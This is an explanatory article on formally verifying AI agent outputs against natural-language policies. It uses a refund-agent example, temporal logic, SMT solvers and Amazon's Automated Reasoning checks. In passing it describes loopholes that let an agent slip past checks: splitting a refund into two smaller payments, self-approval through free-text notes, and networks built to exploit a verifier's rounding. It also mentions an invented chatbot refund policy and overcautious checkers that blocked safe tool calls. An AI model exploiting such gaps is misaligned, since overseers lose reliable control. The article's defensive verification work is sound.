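# Verifying AI outputs against qualitative mandates with abstract interpretation

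## What a mandate, a verifier and a guarantee are

Companies and public bodies that deploy AI systems mostly use ordinary language to tell those systems how to behave. The instructions sit in a system prompt, which the model reads before any user message, and there can be many of them. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) report that the base system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 is 3,685 words long and estimate that New York City's MyCity chatbot was subject to more than 2,000 distinct rules. Models do not always follow such instructions. On one benchmark the paper cites, the share of instructions followed fell from above 0.9 with a single instruction to below 0.6 with six.

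A verifier is a separate component that checks what an AI system produced. The check can be as rough as a second language model's opinion of the answer or as rigorous as a mathematical proof. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for analysing computer programs, produces proofs. It computes an over-estimate that includes everything a program could do, so a property true of the whole over-estimate is also true of the program. The value of such a proof for a rule like "do not mislead customers" depends on exactly what the verifier checks and what criterion it checks against.

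### Mandates, and a refund agent that has three

A *mandate* is a requirement on an AI system's behaviour, stated in ordinary language by whoever is responsible for the system. A language model can produce an informal assessment of a mandate, but a proof needs a *specification*, a precise statement in logic or code that stands in for the mandate and that a machine can check.

Take an online shop that runs a refund agent. The agent is a language model that chats with customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds through the shop's payment system. The shop gives it three mandates:

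- M1: no refund above 200 euros without a manager's approval.
- M2: never send one customer's data to another.
- M3: do not mislead customers about their rights.

M1 depends on a number and the order of two events. Anyone with the agent's log can check compliance by finding each refund above 200 euros and looking for an earlier approval. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give almost the same rule as an example from finance (no transaction above $10,000 without human authorization). They write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually, or until something else happens. The approval has to be for that particular refund, because if the specification only required some earlier approval, a manager's approval of one customer's refund would also permit a large refund to the next customer.

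Compliance with M2 depends on where data flows, which often can't be determined from the text of a message. A street address in a reply to a customer is harmless if it is her own, but a violation if the agent copied it from someone else's order. Checking M2 therefore requires tracing the value back to its source. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent makes a series of tool calls that are each authorised and well formed but together break the rule.

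Checking a reply against M3 takes judgement. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot, which had made up a refund policy. That case was easy because the policy did not exist. A reply can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. For instance, it might tell a customer with a faulty product about the shop's 14-day return window but omit that the law gives her much longer. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a customer would get the wrong idea, and there is no threshold or order of events to check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which calls for quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, describes the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a robust formal version of the rule would need a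 very detailed model of the world.

M3 is therefore a *qualitative mandate*, meaning that its terms need judgement and have no agreed numerical measure. "Qualitative" has another sense in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) uses it for the question of whether a property holds with probability 0 or 1, and "quantitative" for the question of how large the probability is. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) draws a similar line between a probability and a definite yes or no. M1 is qualitative in that sense but not in the one used here, because comparing a sum with 200 takes no judgement.

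### Three verdicts

A *verifier* takes a specification and an output, a system or a record of actions, and returns "complies", "violates" or "undecided". It is *sound* if it never returns "complies" when the specification is violated, and *complete* if it always returns "complies" when the specification is met. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that always returns "undecided" is sound and one that always returns "complies" is complete. A *false alarm* occurs when the specification is met but the verifier does not return "complies".

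Having both at once is hard because, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide non-trivial properties of what programs do. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) conclude that a tool must therefore give up full automation, give up generality, or give up completeness and accept false alarms. They treat soundness as a requirement of every formal method, so giving it up is not an option. The trade-off looks worse for agents built on language models. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and semantically grounded and that also left the agent able to do its job.

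Soundness is preferred because a wrong "complies" can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm on M1 means that a manager reviews a refund that was in order, whereas a wrong "complies" on M2 means that a stranger has a customer's address. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, scores tools with a similar asymmetry. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct refutation, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong result. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must supply an input that breaks the property, and the organisers run that input through the network.

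"Undecided" can have several causes, and they call for different responses. The verifier may have run out of time, or its over-estimate may be too coarse. The record may lack the fact that matters. Pitis and colleagues trained a model that reads a conversation and a list of criteria and returns "yes", "no" or "N/A" for each, and their "N/A" covers both a rule that does not apply and a rule that applies but that nobody could settle from the record. They point out that a deployer can ignore the first and may want to escalate the second. (Theirs is also a verifier without a soundness guarantee. It learned from labels that other models generated, and those labels matched the majority of human annotators on 88.4 per cent of the 69 items that could be scored in an audit.)

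A verifier may also be unable to decide because the run is not over. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines a monitor, which is a verifier that watches a system while it runs. The monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and otherwise no verdict yet. Under M1, an open conversation with no large refund is therefore undecided, because the next action could still break the rule. Once the agent issues a refund of 250 euros without approval, the verdict is "violates", and no later action can change it. The verdict can be "complies" only once the conversation closes.

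### Four things one can verify

People say that "the AI" has been verified when they may mean any of four quite different objects.

The smallest guarantee covers one finished answer. "Verified" then means that this text, in this context, meets the specification. The next customer gets a different text, which has to be checked separately. Pitis and colleagues consider only questions that a human auditor could answer from the record alone, such as whether a response cites the regulation it applies. Whether a response complies with all relevant securities regulations is too broad a question until somebody has broken it down into smaller ones.

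A language model does not have one answer to a prompt, though. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. So the second object is all answers to one prompt. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, define the quantity of interest as

P = Σ μ(s), summed over all complete answers s that pass Φ.

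Here μ(s) is the probability that the model produces the answer s, and Φ is an *oracle*, a fixed, deterministic test of whether a complete answer meets the specification. Their verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on P and compares them with a threshold that the user picks. If the threshold is 0.99, a prompt with bounds of 0.992 and 0.999 is classed as safe, one with bounds of 0.90 and 0.97 is classed as risky, and one with bounds of 0.97 and 0.995 is left undecided. A prompt verified at 0.99 may still produce a violating answer up to one time in a hundred. The result also depends on Φ. For M3, the oracle might be an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to decide whether an answer meets a requirement. The result would then bound how often the judge approves the agent's answers, which is not quite the same as how often those answers avoid misleading customers.

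The third object is a neural network over a whole set of inputs, which is where abstract interpretation has had most of its success in AI. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, describe a specification as a precondition φ, which fixes a set of inputs, and a postcondition ψ, which fixes the acceptable outputs. A network f is "verified" if f(φ) ⊆ ψ, meaning that every input in the set leads to an acceptable output. In their example, the network correctly classifies a photograph as a car, and the property is that it still does so after any rotation of up to d degrees either way. The proof has to cover all of these rotations, and there are infinitely many.

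The refund shop could use this if it had, say, a small network that scores requests for fraud. It might want a proof that no request under 50 euros from someone who has been a customer for more than a year scores high enough to be blocked, whatever the other fields contain. Singh and colleagues would call that a global property because, unlike the property in the car example, it does not start from one sample input. They note that global properties give stronger guarantees but are difficult to formulate for images and text, where a single input feature, such as one pixel, has no clear meaning. They are easier to formulate for the fraud score because its inputs are things like amounts and dates. None of M1 to M3 has this form as it stands.

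The last is the *trace*, the ordered record of an agent's actions, tool calls and observations. Li and colleagues define the problem as deciding whether a finite trace satisfies every statement in a policy. "Verified" then means that this run broke no rule. M1 and M2 suit this kind of check because both concern the order of events and where values went. But the verdict is only as good as the record. Li and colleagues assume a complete trace, and they are explicit that computation inside an opaque script never appears in it. This leaves a gap for M2, because the trace may show that the agent ran a script over two customers' files without showing what the script copied. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replayed recorded runs from existing agent-security benchmarks, supports this point. Its central finding is that the value of checking traces depends as much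 on what they record as on what the specification language can express.

A shop would presumably most like a proof about the whole agent, covering every conversation it could have with any customer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying a whole system in advance as currently impractical if the system contains a large language model. It presents run-time checks as a complement to such verification, not a replacement.

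### Testing and proof

Testing means running the system on a sample of cases and checking the results. Suppose the refund agent breaks M2 in one conversation out of a thousand. A test of 1,000 independent conversations then has about a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.999 to the power 1,000), and a shop with 10,000 conversations a day would leak somebody's data about ten times daily. More thorough testing helps, but it can still miss failures. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release and that users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say the usual target for safety-critical computer systems is less than one failure in a billion demands, and they judge testing alone insufficient for that.

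Testing does have an advantage for M3, because a person can read 200 transcripts and say which ones are misleading without anyone writing a specification first.

A proof covers every case within its stated assumptions, including untested ones, but those assumptions may not hold in practice. Many verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of the arithmetic on the machine they run on. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The result shows that a guarantee holds only for the arithmetic the verifier assumed. Because these networks were designed to deceive, it does not show how often rounding would invalidate a proof about an ordinary one. Rounding has also caused trouble in VNN-COMP, whose earlier editions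 accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then in principle prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026, only a counterexample that satisfies the original specification exactly can overturn another tool's proof.

For a mandate, the most important assumption is that the specification captures what the mandate's author meant. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), which deals with programs generated together with a formal contract, notes that the prover shows that the code satisfies the contract, but not that the contract fully expresses the original requirement. The assumption can fail even for M1. A shop might prove that its agent never makes a single payment above 200 euros without approval, but the agent could still refund a 300-euro order in two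 payments of 150 euros.

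## Turning a mandate into a specification

The loophole of the two 150-euro payments comes from the translation of M1. The translator had to decide what "refund above 200 euros" refers to and chose the individual payment. Every translation involves choices like this, and they are easier to spot when the translator works in steps: extracting the individual requirements from the text, deciding which ones a machine can check, defining which facts the rules may mention, writing each rule, and comparing the result with what the mandate's author wanted.

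### Finding the requirements

Real policy documents seldom separate their requirements as clearly as M1 to M3 do. A sentence such as "large refunds need a manager's approval, and agents should record the reason and handle complaints politely" contains three requirements. A machine can check the approval and whether the agent filled in a reason, but not whether the reason is good. Assessing politeness takes judgement, so that requirement belongs with M3.

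Language models can do this sorting, but incompletely. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) gave Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview informal descriptions of three robot scenarios, one of them a robot that delivers coffee. The team had listed 71 requirements by hand. The model produced 55, of which 24 matched the list, 21 matched it partly and 10 did not match. The paper's figure of 81.8 per cent for this stage is the share of the model's requirements that matched fully or partly, so it does not reflect the 28 listed requirements that the model missed. The model tended to leave out preconditions and the handling of failures, and it added plausible requirements that the descriptions did not contain, such as a safe following distance.

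For a verifier, omitting a requirement is worse than inventing one. An invented requirement causes false alarms, which somebody will probably notice, but nothing checks a requirement that was left out of the specification, so a later verdict of "complies" does not cover it.

The next stage of the pipeline discards requirements the formal model cannot express: those about unobservable things, qualitative design aims, or events outside the model. The same language model classified 63 of the 71 requirements correctly, keeping 49 of the 52 checkable ones and letting through 5 of the 19 uncheckable ones. Tagliaferro and colleagues expect later checks to catch those five, but they fed each stage hand-made input instead of the previous stage's output, so the experiment did not test this or show how errors accumulate. If errors at each stage are independent and the final translation stage has its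 measured accuracy of 77.8 per cent, roughly 44 per cent of checkable requirements would get through all three stages correctly (0.606 × 0.942 × 0.778). This estimate is crude because one requirement can become several formal queries.

In the refund shop, this kind of filter would keep M1, keep M2 if the log records where each value came from, and remove M3. The shop still has to comply with M3, so it needs a record of what the filter removed.

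### Fixing the facts

A rule can refer only to facts that are in the log or can be computed from it. M1 uses three: whether the agent issues refund x, the amount of x, and whether a manager approves x. Each needs a definition. For example, an approval might be an entry that only a manager's account can create. If the checker accepted a free-text note reading "approved by manager", the agent could approve its own refunds.

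Matching the words of a requirement to the variables of a system is tedious by hand. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers using NASA's toolchain for aerospace software rewrite each requirement in FRETish, a restricted form of English that a tool turns into logic, and then link every term to a program variable themselves. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do both jobs. The model first writes a readable intermediate specification, which a person can compare with the original requirement, and then turns it into assertions in C code for an automatic verifier. On nine Lockheed Martin control systems, this reached 46.5 per cent verification accuracy, about as good as NASA's tools and with fewer false positives. The figure does not measure translation alone, since 29 of the requirements had no settled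 answer even in the reference results, mostly because the calculations were too complex. The models sometimes misread a requirement, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people still have to monitor them.

The facts are easier to get from an agent's tool calls than from its prose. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that checks a model's reasoning and tool calls against a written policy while the model works. One rule in its retail example requires the refund for a cancelled order to go back to the original payment source. The checker compares the payment source with the refund target and returns "unknown" if either has not yet appeared. The team found no errors in extracting such values across 14,600 tool calls. M3 has no comparable field, because no tool call has an argument for the impression left on the customer.

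### M1 as a temporal-logic rule

With the facts fixed, M1 becomes

G ( (refund(x) ∧ amount(x) > 200) → Once approve(x) )

- x stands for one refund request. The checker applies a separate copy of the rule to each request in the log.
- refund(x) is true at the step where the agent pays out x, and approve(x) at the step where a manager approves it.
- ∧ means "and".
- → means "implies". The whole implication is false only if the left side is true and the right side false.
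- Once means "now or at some earlier step".
- G means "always", which for a finished log is every recorded step.

Suppose a manager approves refund 17 at step 2, and the agent pays out 250 euros for refund 17 at step 3 and 300 euros for refund 18 at step 4. Step 3 complies because the manager approved refund 17 at step 2. At step 4, the left side of the implication is true for refund 18, but there is no approval of refund 18, so the implication is false. That makes the whole formula false, so the verdict is "violates".

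Many tools only have operators that look forward in time. In those tools, the same rule is ¬big(x) W approve(x), where big(x) stands for the left side of the rule above, ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". The formula says that no large payout of x happens before x is approved, and that none ever happens if x is never approved. A monitor for this rule only has to store whether each request has been approved.

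Neither version closes the loophole. For that, the rule has to use a running total:

G ( (refund(x) ∧ total(order(x)) > 200) → Once approve(order(x)) )

Here total is everything the agent has refunded on that order so far, including x. The second payment of 150 euros brings it to 300, so it needs an approval. Standard temporal logic cannot add or count, a limit that Wang and colleagues list for FRETish. People usually work around this with an auxiliary variable that the program updates at each step, and Wang and colleagues' system generates such variables itself. But under the new rule, once a manager has approved 250 euros on an order, the agent can refund any amount on it. So the approval also needs an amount, which must be at least the total.

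A customer might also place two orders of 150 euros and return both. M1 does not specify whether the limit applies per payment, order, customer or day. Logic cannot settle this, so the shop has to decide.

### Duties, permissions and exceptions

Temporal logic separates runs that comply from runs that don't. Company policies also contain permissions, waivers and duties that arise only after something has gone wrong. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, has operators for these. OB p means that p is obligatory. PE p means that p is permitted, and is short for ¬OB ¬p, which means there is no duty to refrain from p. A prohibition is a duty to refrain, so M2 becomes OB ¬send(d, c) for any data d that belongs to someone other than customer c.

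Suppose the shop adds that the agent must report any leak of customer data to the data-protection officer within a day. A run that contains a leak has already broken M2, so a verifier that returns only one verdict for the whole policy will return the same one whether or not the agent reports the leak. But the shop cares a great deal whether the report went out. A deontic policy language therefore tracks the duty to report over time. The leak creates the duty, and the agent then fulfils it, misses the deadline, or receives a waiver. Rei, a policy language from the early 2000s, has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and such waivers, called dispensations. Widely used access-control languages such as XACML and Cedar are mainly for deciding whether to permit or deny a request.

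Duties can also conflict. A customer might ask why her refund is late when the true reason is that the shop suspects another customer at the same address of fraud. If someone had translated part of M3 as "always give the true reason when asked", the agent would have a duty to tell her and, under M2, a duty not to. The policy can give M2 precedence, or the author can weaken the M3 rule to "never give a false reason", which lets the agent decline to explain. Software can detect that two rules conflict, but whoever is responsible for the agent has to decide how to rank them.

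Exceptions are harder because nobody has a full list of them. M2 presumably doesn't apply if the other customer has consented, or if a court orders disclosure. Each known exception adds a condition to the left of the arrow. For unknown exceptions, the shop can only choose between a strict default that will sometimes block a proper reply and a loose one that will sometimes let an improper reply through.

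### What M3 leaves over

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why rules in ordinary language leave some cases unsettled. General terms have what he called open texture, meaning a core of clear cases and a fringe of disputed ones. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought better drafting could not remove the fringe, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and do not settle what they want in an unforeseen case until it comes up.

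M1 also has some open texture. A 250-euro voucher may or may not be a refund, and a deputy may or may not count as a manager. The shop can settle these points by decree and lose very little, because it mainly wants to limit what the agent can spend alone. A decree about "misleading" is riskier. An invented refund policy is clearly misleading and a full, accurate answer clearly isn't, but some replies fall in between, such as "Claims under the legal guarantee can take several weeks. Most customers choose our 20-euro voucher, which arrives today." Both sentences may be true, yet some readers will call the reply helpful and others will say that it discourages customers from using their rights. "Undecided" is the right verdict here because readers disagree about what counts as misleading. In Bhat and colleagues' refund check, the verdict is undecided because the log lacks an entry that would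 settle it.

What one can do with M3 is derive conditions that any reply must meet if it is not to mislead:

- N1: every deadline or entitlement that a reply states matches the shop's table of rights for that product, country and purchase date.
- N2: the agent never tells a customer that she cannot have a refund when the order system lists her as eligible.
- N3: if a customer reports a fault and a reply mentions the 14-day return window, the conversation also mentions the legal guarantee before it ends.

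If F means "now or at some later step" and ∨ means "or", N3 becomes G((fault ∧ window) → (Once guarantee ∨ F guarantee)). Here, fault stays true once the customer has reported one. This condition is still debatable, because a customer who has just quoted the guarantee is unlikely to be misled by a reply that leaves it out. A person or an LLM judge also has to read the reply to decide whether it "mentions" the guarantee.

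If N1, N2 and N3 are all necessary conditions for M3, a reply that breaks any of them violates M3. But a reply that passes all three, as the voucher reply does, may still mislead through its emphasis, an omission nobody thought to list, or what this customer already believes. A verifier that checks only N1 to N3 can therefore justifiably report that a reply violates M3, but never that it complies.

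A verdict of "complies" requires a condition that is sufficient for compliance. The shop could have a lawyer approve 40 standard answers, each for a precisely described situation, and count a reply as compliant only if it is the approved answer for the customer's situation. This condition can be checked and is about as safe as the lawyer's judgment, but it would reject nearly everything useful that a language model might write. Automatic translation of vague policies also tends to produce overly strict conditions. Bhat and colleagues generated checkers for a safety benchmark whose policy warns, among other things, against calling tools before obtaining the necessary information. The checkers raised the agent's safety score from 48.75 to 58.34 per cent, but because the policy is vague, they were overcautious and also blocked tool calls in tasks that the agent could have completed safely.

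### How accurately language models translate

Dantas and colleagues' survey of agent safety calls specification the bottleneck of the field. Their main evidence is that language models correctly translate only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and those that should hold at the end, and a planning program searches for actions that lead from the start to the end.

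Both numbers come from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, a benchmark of 145,918 pairs of text and PDDL. The pairs cover three toy worlds, in which a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without any examples, and the higher one is for Gemma 2 27B, a small open model that the team had trained on the task. Their algorithm checks a translation by turning it and the reference version into graphs of objects and facts. It adds every unstated fact that must hold whenever the goal is reached, then looks for a renaming of the objects that makes the graphs identical. This check is much stricter than earlier ones. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent were well-formed and 94.4 per cent had a solution, so about 70 per cent described a solvable problem other than the one in the text.

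Some of these errors were rather shallow. The models often assigned types to objects, as many published PDDL examples do, but the benchmark's block-stacking and ball-carrying worlds have no types. Accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored types.

More recent models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran about 60 Planetarium problems per model and allowed up to three attempts, with feedback from a parser, a planner and a language-model critic.

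| Model | Study | Correct, no example | Correct, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | 24.8% | – |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | Zuo and colleagues | 34.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Rosa and colleagues | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

The extra attempts explain little of the difference, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 already scored 93 and 97 per cent on the first try without an example. The small sample is a bigger concern. Planetarium has also been public since 2024, so the newer models may have seen parts of it in training. Still, the survey's range no longer describes what the best models can do with simple, fully stated problems. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports a similar result from industry.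 Six models translated goals that video game testers had written informally. All six got more than 92 per cent right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 96. Ambiguous wording caused some of the errors.

Results look worse for problems with numbers and durations. The two stronger models in Rosa and colleagues' study matched the reference in only 6.7 to 25 per cent of these cases, although 93 to 100 per cent of their translations passed every automatic check. The real accuracy is somewhere in between, because a match requires the same encoding as the reference, which rules out some translations that are only encoded differently. The automatic checks are too weak to show how accurate the translations are. When the team judged 24 translations themselves, they agreed with the critic on 13. Three of the 12 translations that the critic had accepted were unfaithful to the text.

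Tagliaferro and colleagues report that their translation stage was correct for 77.8 per cent of 72 queries, but this figure relies partly on a language model's judgement, which is a reason for caution. Of the 72 queries, 69 compiled and 25 were identical to the reference. Another 31 counted as correct because the model judged them equivalent to the reference, and in one scenario it accepted all 25 queries it was given.

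None of these scores bears on M3. Each depends on a reference translation that experts accept as right, and nobody has one for "misleading".

### What a Lean proof covers

A correct specification still needs a program to check outputs against it, and that program can have bugs. Bhat and colleagues address this with Lean, a programming language that also supports mathematical proofs, which a small, trusted program checks. A language model (Claude Opus 4.7 in their experiments) reads the policy and writes a formal specification of each rule, a checker for it, and a proof that the checker gives the right answer on every input. If the proof fails, the model can try again with the error message. A person then has to read only the specification, which saves a lot of work when the policy is long.

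The team tested this on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service cases under a written policy. An agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B scored 32.17 per cent without checkers. It scored 83.77 per cent with the Lean checkers and 87.70 per cent with hand-validated Python checkers.

Write V for the checker and S for the specification. What Lean establishes is

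for every record t: V(t) = "complies" exactly when S(t) is true.

The mandate cannot appear in this statement, because the mandate is an English sentence and a theorem only relates formal objects. One could write another formula meant to capture the mandate and prove that S agrees with it, but the proof would not show that this formula matches the mandate. If S is the single-payment version of M1, Lean will certify a checker that approves the two payments of 150 euros.

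The same benchmark contains a real case, in which the policy limits a data top-up to "at most 2GB" but the scoring expects exactly 2. A checker proven correct against the written policy would accept a 1GB top-up, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Bhat and colleagues found the gap by examining failed runs. The agent reached only 42.11 per cent with checkers derived from the policy alone, and 71.10 per cent after they added rules based on such runs.

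### Comparing the specification with the mandate

People have to make that comparison, and the mandate's author must be one of them, because an engineer cannot know whether the limit was meant per payment or per order. Reading formulas is a poor way to do it, since most managers can't read them and those who can tend to see what they expect. Some translation tools use questions instead. Dantas and colleagues describe one, NL2Spec, that prompts the user to clarify ambiguous requirements.

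Concrete cases work well for this. Someone writes a dozen short logs, including awkward ones, and the manager marks each as acceptable or not before seeing what the candidate rules return. For M1, some of them might be:

| Case | Single-payment rule | Running-total rule |
|---|---|---|
| 250 euros, approval first | complies | complies |
| 250 euros, approval afterwards | violates | violates |
| Two payments of 150 euros on one order, no approval | complies | violates |
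| Two orders, 150 euros refunded on each, no approval | complies | complies |
| Voucher for 250 euros, no approval | complies | complies |

The third row shows which of the two rules the manager meant, and the last two rows can show that she meant neither. If she objects to the voucher, for example, the definition of refund(x) has to include the voucher tool, but the formula can stay as it is.

It is also worth checking that at least one normal log satisfies all the rules together and that each rule can fail. A rule whose "if" condition is never true, perhaps because the log stores amounts in cents under another name, always returns "complies".

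For M3, the shop should ask several people to mark the same replies independently. If they agree that a reply misleads but it passes N1 to N3, the specification may need another condition. It is better to send replies they disagree on to a person, because a new condition would only impose one reader's view on the others.

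## Checking one finished answer

Suppose the shop is happy with its rules and wants to check one reply before the customer sees it. The customer wrote, "My kettle has stopped working. I bought it from you ten months ago. Can you help?" The refund agent's draft reply is, "I'm sorry to hear that. Our 14-day return window has closed, so there is nothing we can do."

Two rules from the shop's table of rights matter here, in simplified form:

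- R1: (faulty ∧ months < 24) → covered. If a product is faulty and the customer bought it less than 24 months ago, the legal guarantee covers it.
- R2: covered → remedy. If the guarantee covers a product, the customer can have a free repair or replacement.

A language model extracts the claims in the exchange, using the variables in the rules. The customer's message supplies two premises, faulty = true and months = 10. The reply correctly states that the return window has closed. It also states that the shop can do nothing, which becomes ¬remedy. The verifier finds that ¬remedy is inconsistent with the rules and the premises, because R1 makes covered true and R2 then makes remedy true. It returns the verdict "violates" and reports R1 and R2 as the deciding rules, which the agent can use to write a better reply.

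### Satisfiability solving

A person can apply two rules by hand, but a real policy may have hundreds. A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. For example, a formula might have three variables, faulty, covered and remedy, and the rules faulty → covered and covered → remedy. If it also requires faulty and ¬remedy, none of the eight possible assignments works, because faulty forces covered, and covered forces remedy, which ¬remedy forbids. The formula is then unsatisfiable. Without the requirement that faulty be true, setting all three variables to false satisfies it. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so solvers avoid trying them all. They work out which values the rules force and, when a guess leads to a contradiction, record the cause to avoid repeating it. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers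 also handle numbers and other kinds of data, so a formula can include conditions such as months < 24. Z3 is a widely used SMT solver.

M stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for a claim in the reply. Two solver queries determine how the claim relates to the rules. The names in the table are the ones Amazon uses in its product.

| Can M, P and C all be true? | Can M, P and ¬C all be true? | Amazon's name | Verdict |
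|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Valid | complies |
| no | yes | Invalid | violates |
| yes | yes | Satisfiable | undecided |
| no | no | Impossible | undecided |

"Valid" means the claim is proved by contradiction, because no situation exists in which the rules and premises hold and the claim is false. "Satisfiable" usually means that a fact is missing. If the customer had not said when she bought the kettle, the solver could return one scenario with months = 10, in which the reply is wrong, and another with months = 30, in which it may be right. The agent could then ask for the date. "Impossible" means that the premises contradict the rules. A verifier that checked only whether the claim could be false would then approve every reply, because anything follows from a contradiction.

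### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells this kind of verifier as part of the safety filters for its Bedrock AI service. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work for Amazon Web Services (AWS), describe the system and report its accuracy in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The accuracy figures are therefore the vendor's own, and the test set is not public.

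One component turns a policy document into variables and rules in advance, and experts can then correct them. When a reply comes in, three language models translate it separately, and a solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three agree. Otherwise, it reports that the translation is ambiguous and returns two competing readings.

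An example about park tickets shows what the solver contributes. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that she can't afford a low-season visit. Paying only in cash, she would need $35.75. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents that count as a dollar at the gate, and using 15 of them brings the total to about $35.34, even though credits lower her discount. The solver found this combination and returned "Satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

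The main test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. Of these, 377 were correct and 186 were not, mostly because the team had removed a necessary condition or reversed the answer. Each method judged every pair three times. Nobody had corrected the rules the system extracted from the documents. The single LLM judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Approvals that were right |
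|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translators | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translator | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| LLM judge, three agreeing votes | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |
| LLM judge, one vote | 35 | 400 | 92.0% |
| LLM judge, one vote, extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 92.7% |

Amazon's headline figure is over 99 per cent "soundness". An and colleagues use that word for the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals (1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent), whereas a verifier that is sound in the logical sense never approves a wrong answer. They acknowledge that abstaining improves this score, and report that the system approved only 14.9 per cent of the correct answers. In *Prove It, Part 2*, a post on Amazon's site for startups, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) state that over 99 per cent of the answers flagged as Valid were flagged correctly.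 In An and colleagues' results that share is 94.4 per cent, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. Buliani and colleagues probably confused the two measures.

Most of the system's advantage over an LLM judge comes from approving fewer answers. Their shares of correct approvals differ by about two percentage points, and with only ten wrong approvals, that gap could easily be chance. An and colleagues accept the lower approval rate because the agent can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. The system itself did the approving, so this does not show how many of the revised answers were correct.

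Correcting the rules by hand helps more. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of work raised the correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44 and removed both wrong approvals. The reviewers had seen about two thirds of the test cases while they worked, so the result is somewhat optimistic. One error they found was that the translation had missed an exception. An early sentence of the policy denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later sentence grants refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. The translation had turned both into strict rules, so a question about denied boarding came back as "Impossible".

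The same approach works on a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each reasoning step into logic, because a correct answer can rest on a faulty argument.

### Dividing the work between code and a judge

Many requirements on a reply are unrelated to entitlements. The shop might want the reply to be under 120 words, link to the returns page and have a friendly tone. A short program can check the length and the link, but not the tone.

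*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes NSVIF, a verifier that sorts requirements along these lines. A language model splits an instruction into constraints and writes a formula for how they combine, for example that one applies only if another does. It then writes a Python checker for each constraint that code can test, and a short LLM-judge prompt for each one that needs judgement. The Z3 solver combines the results into a verdict.

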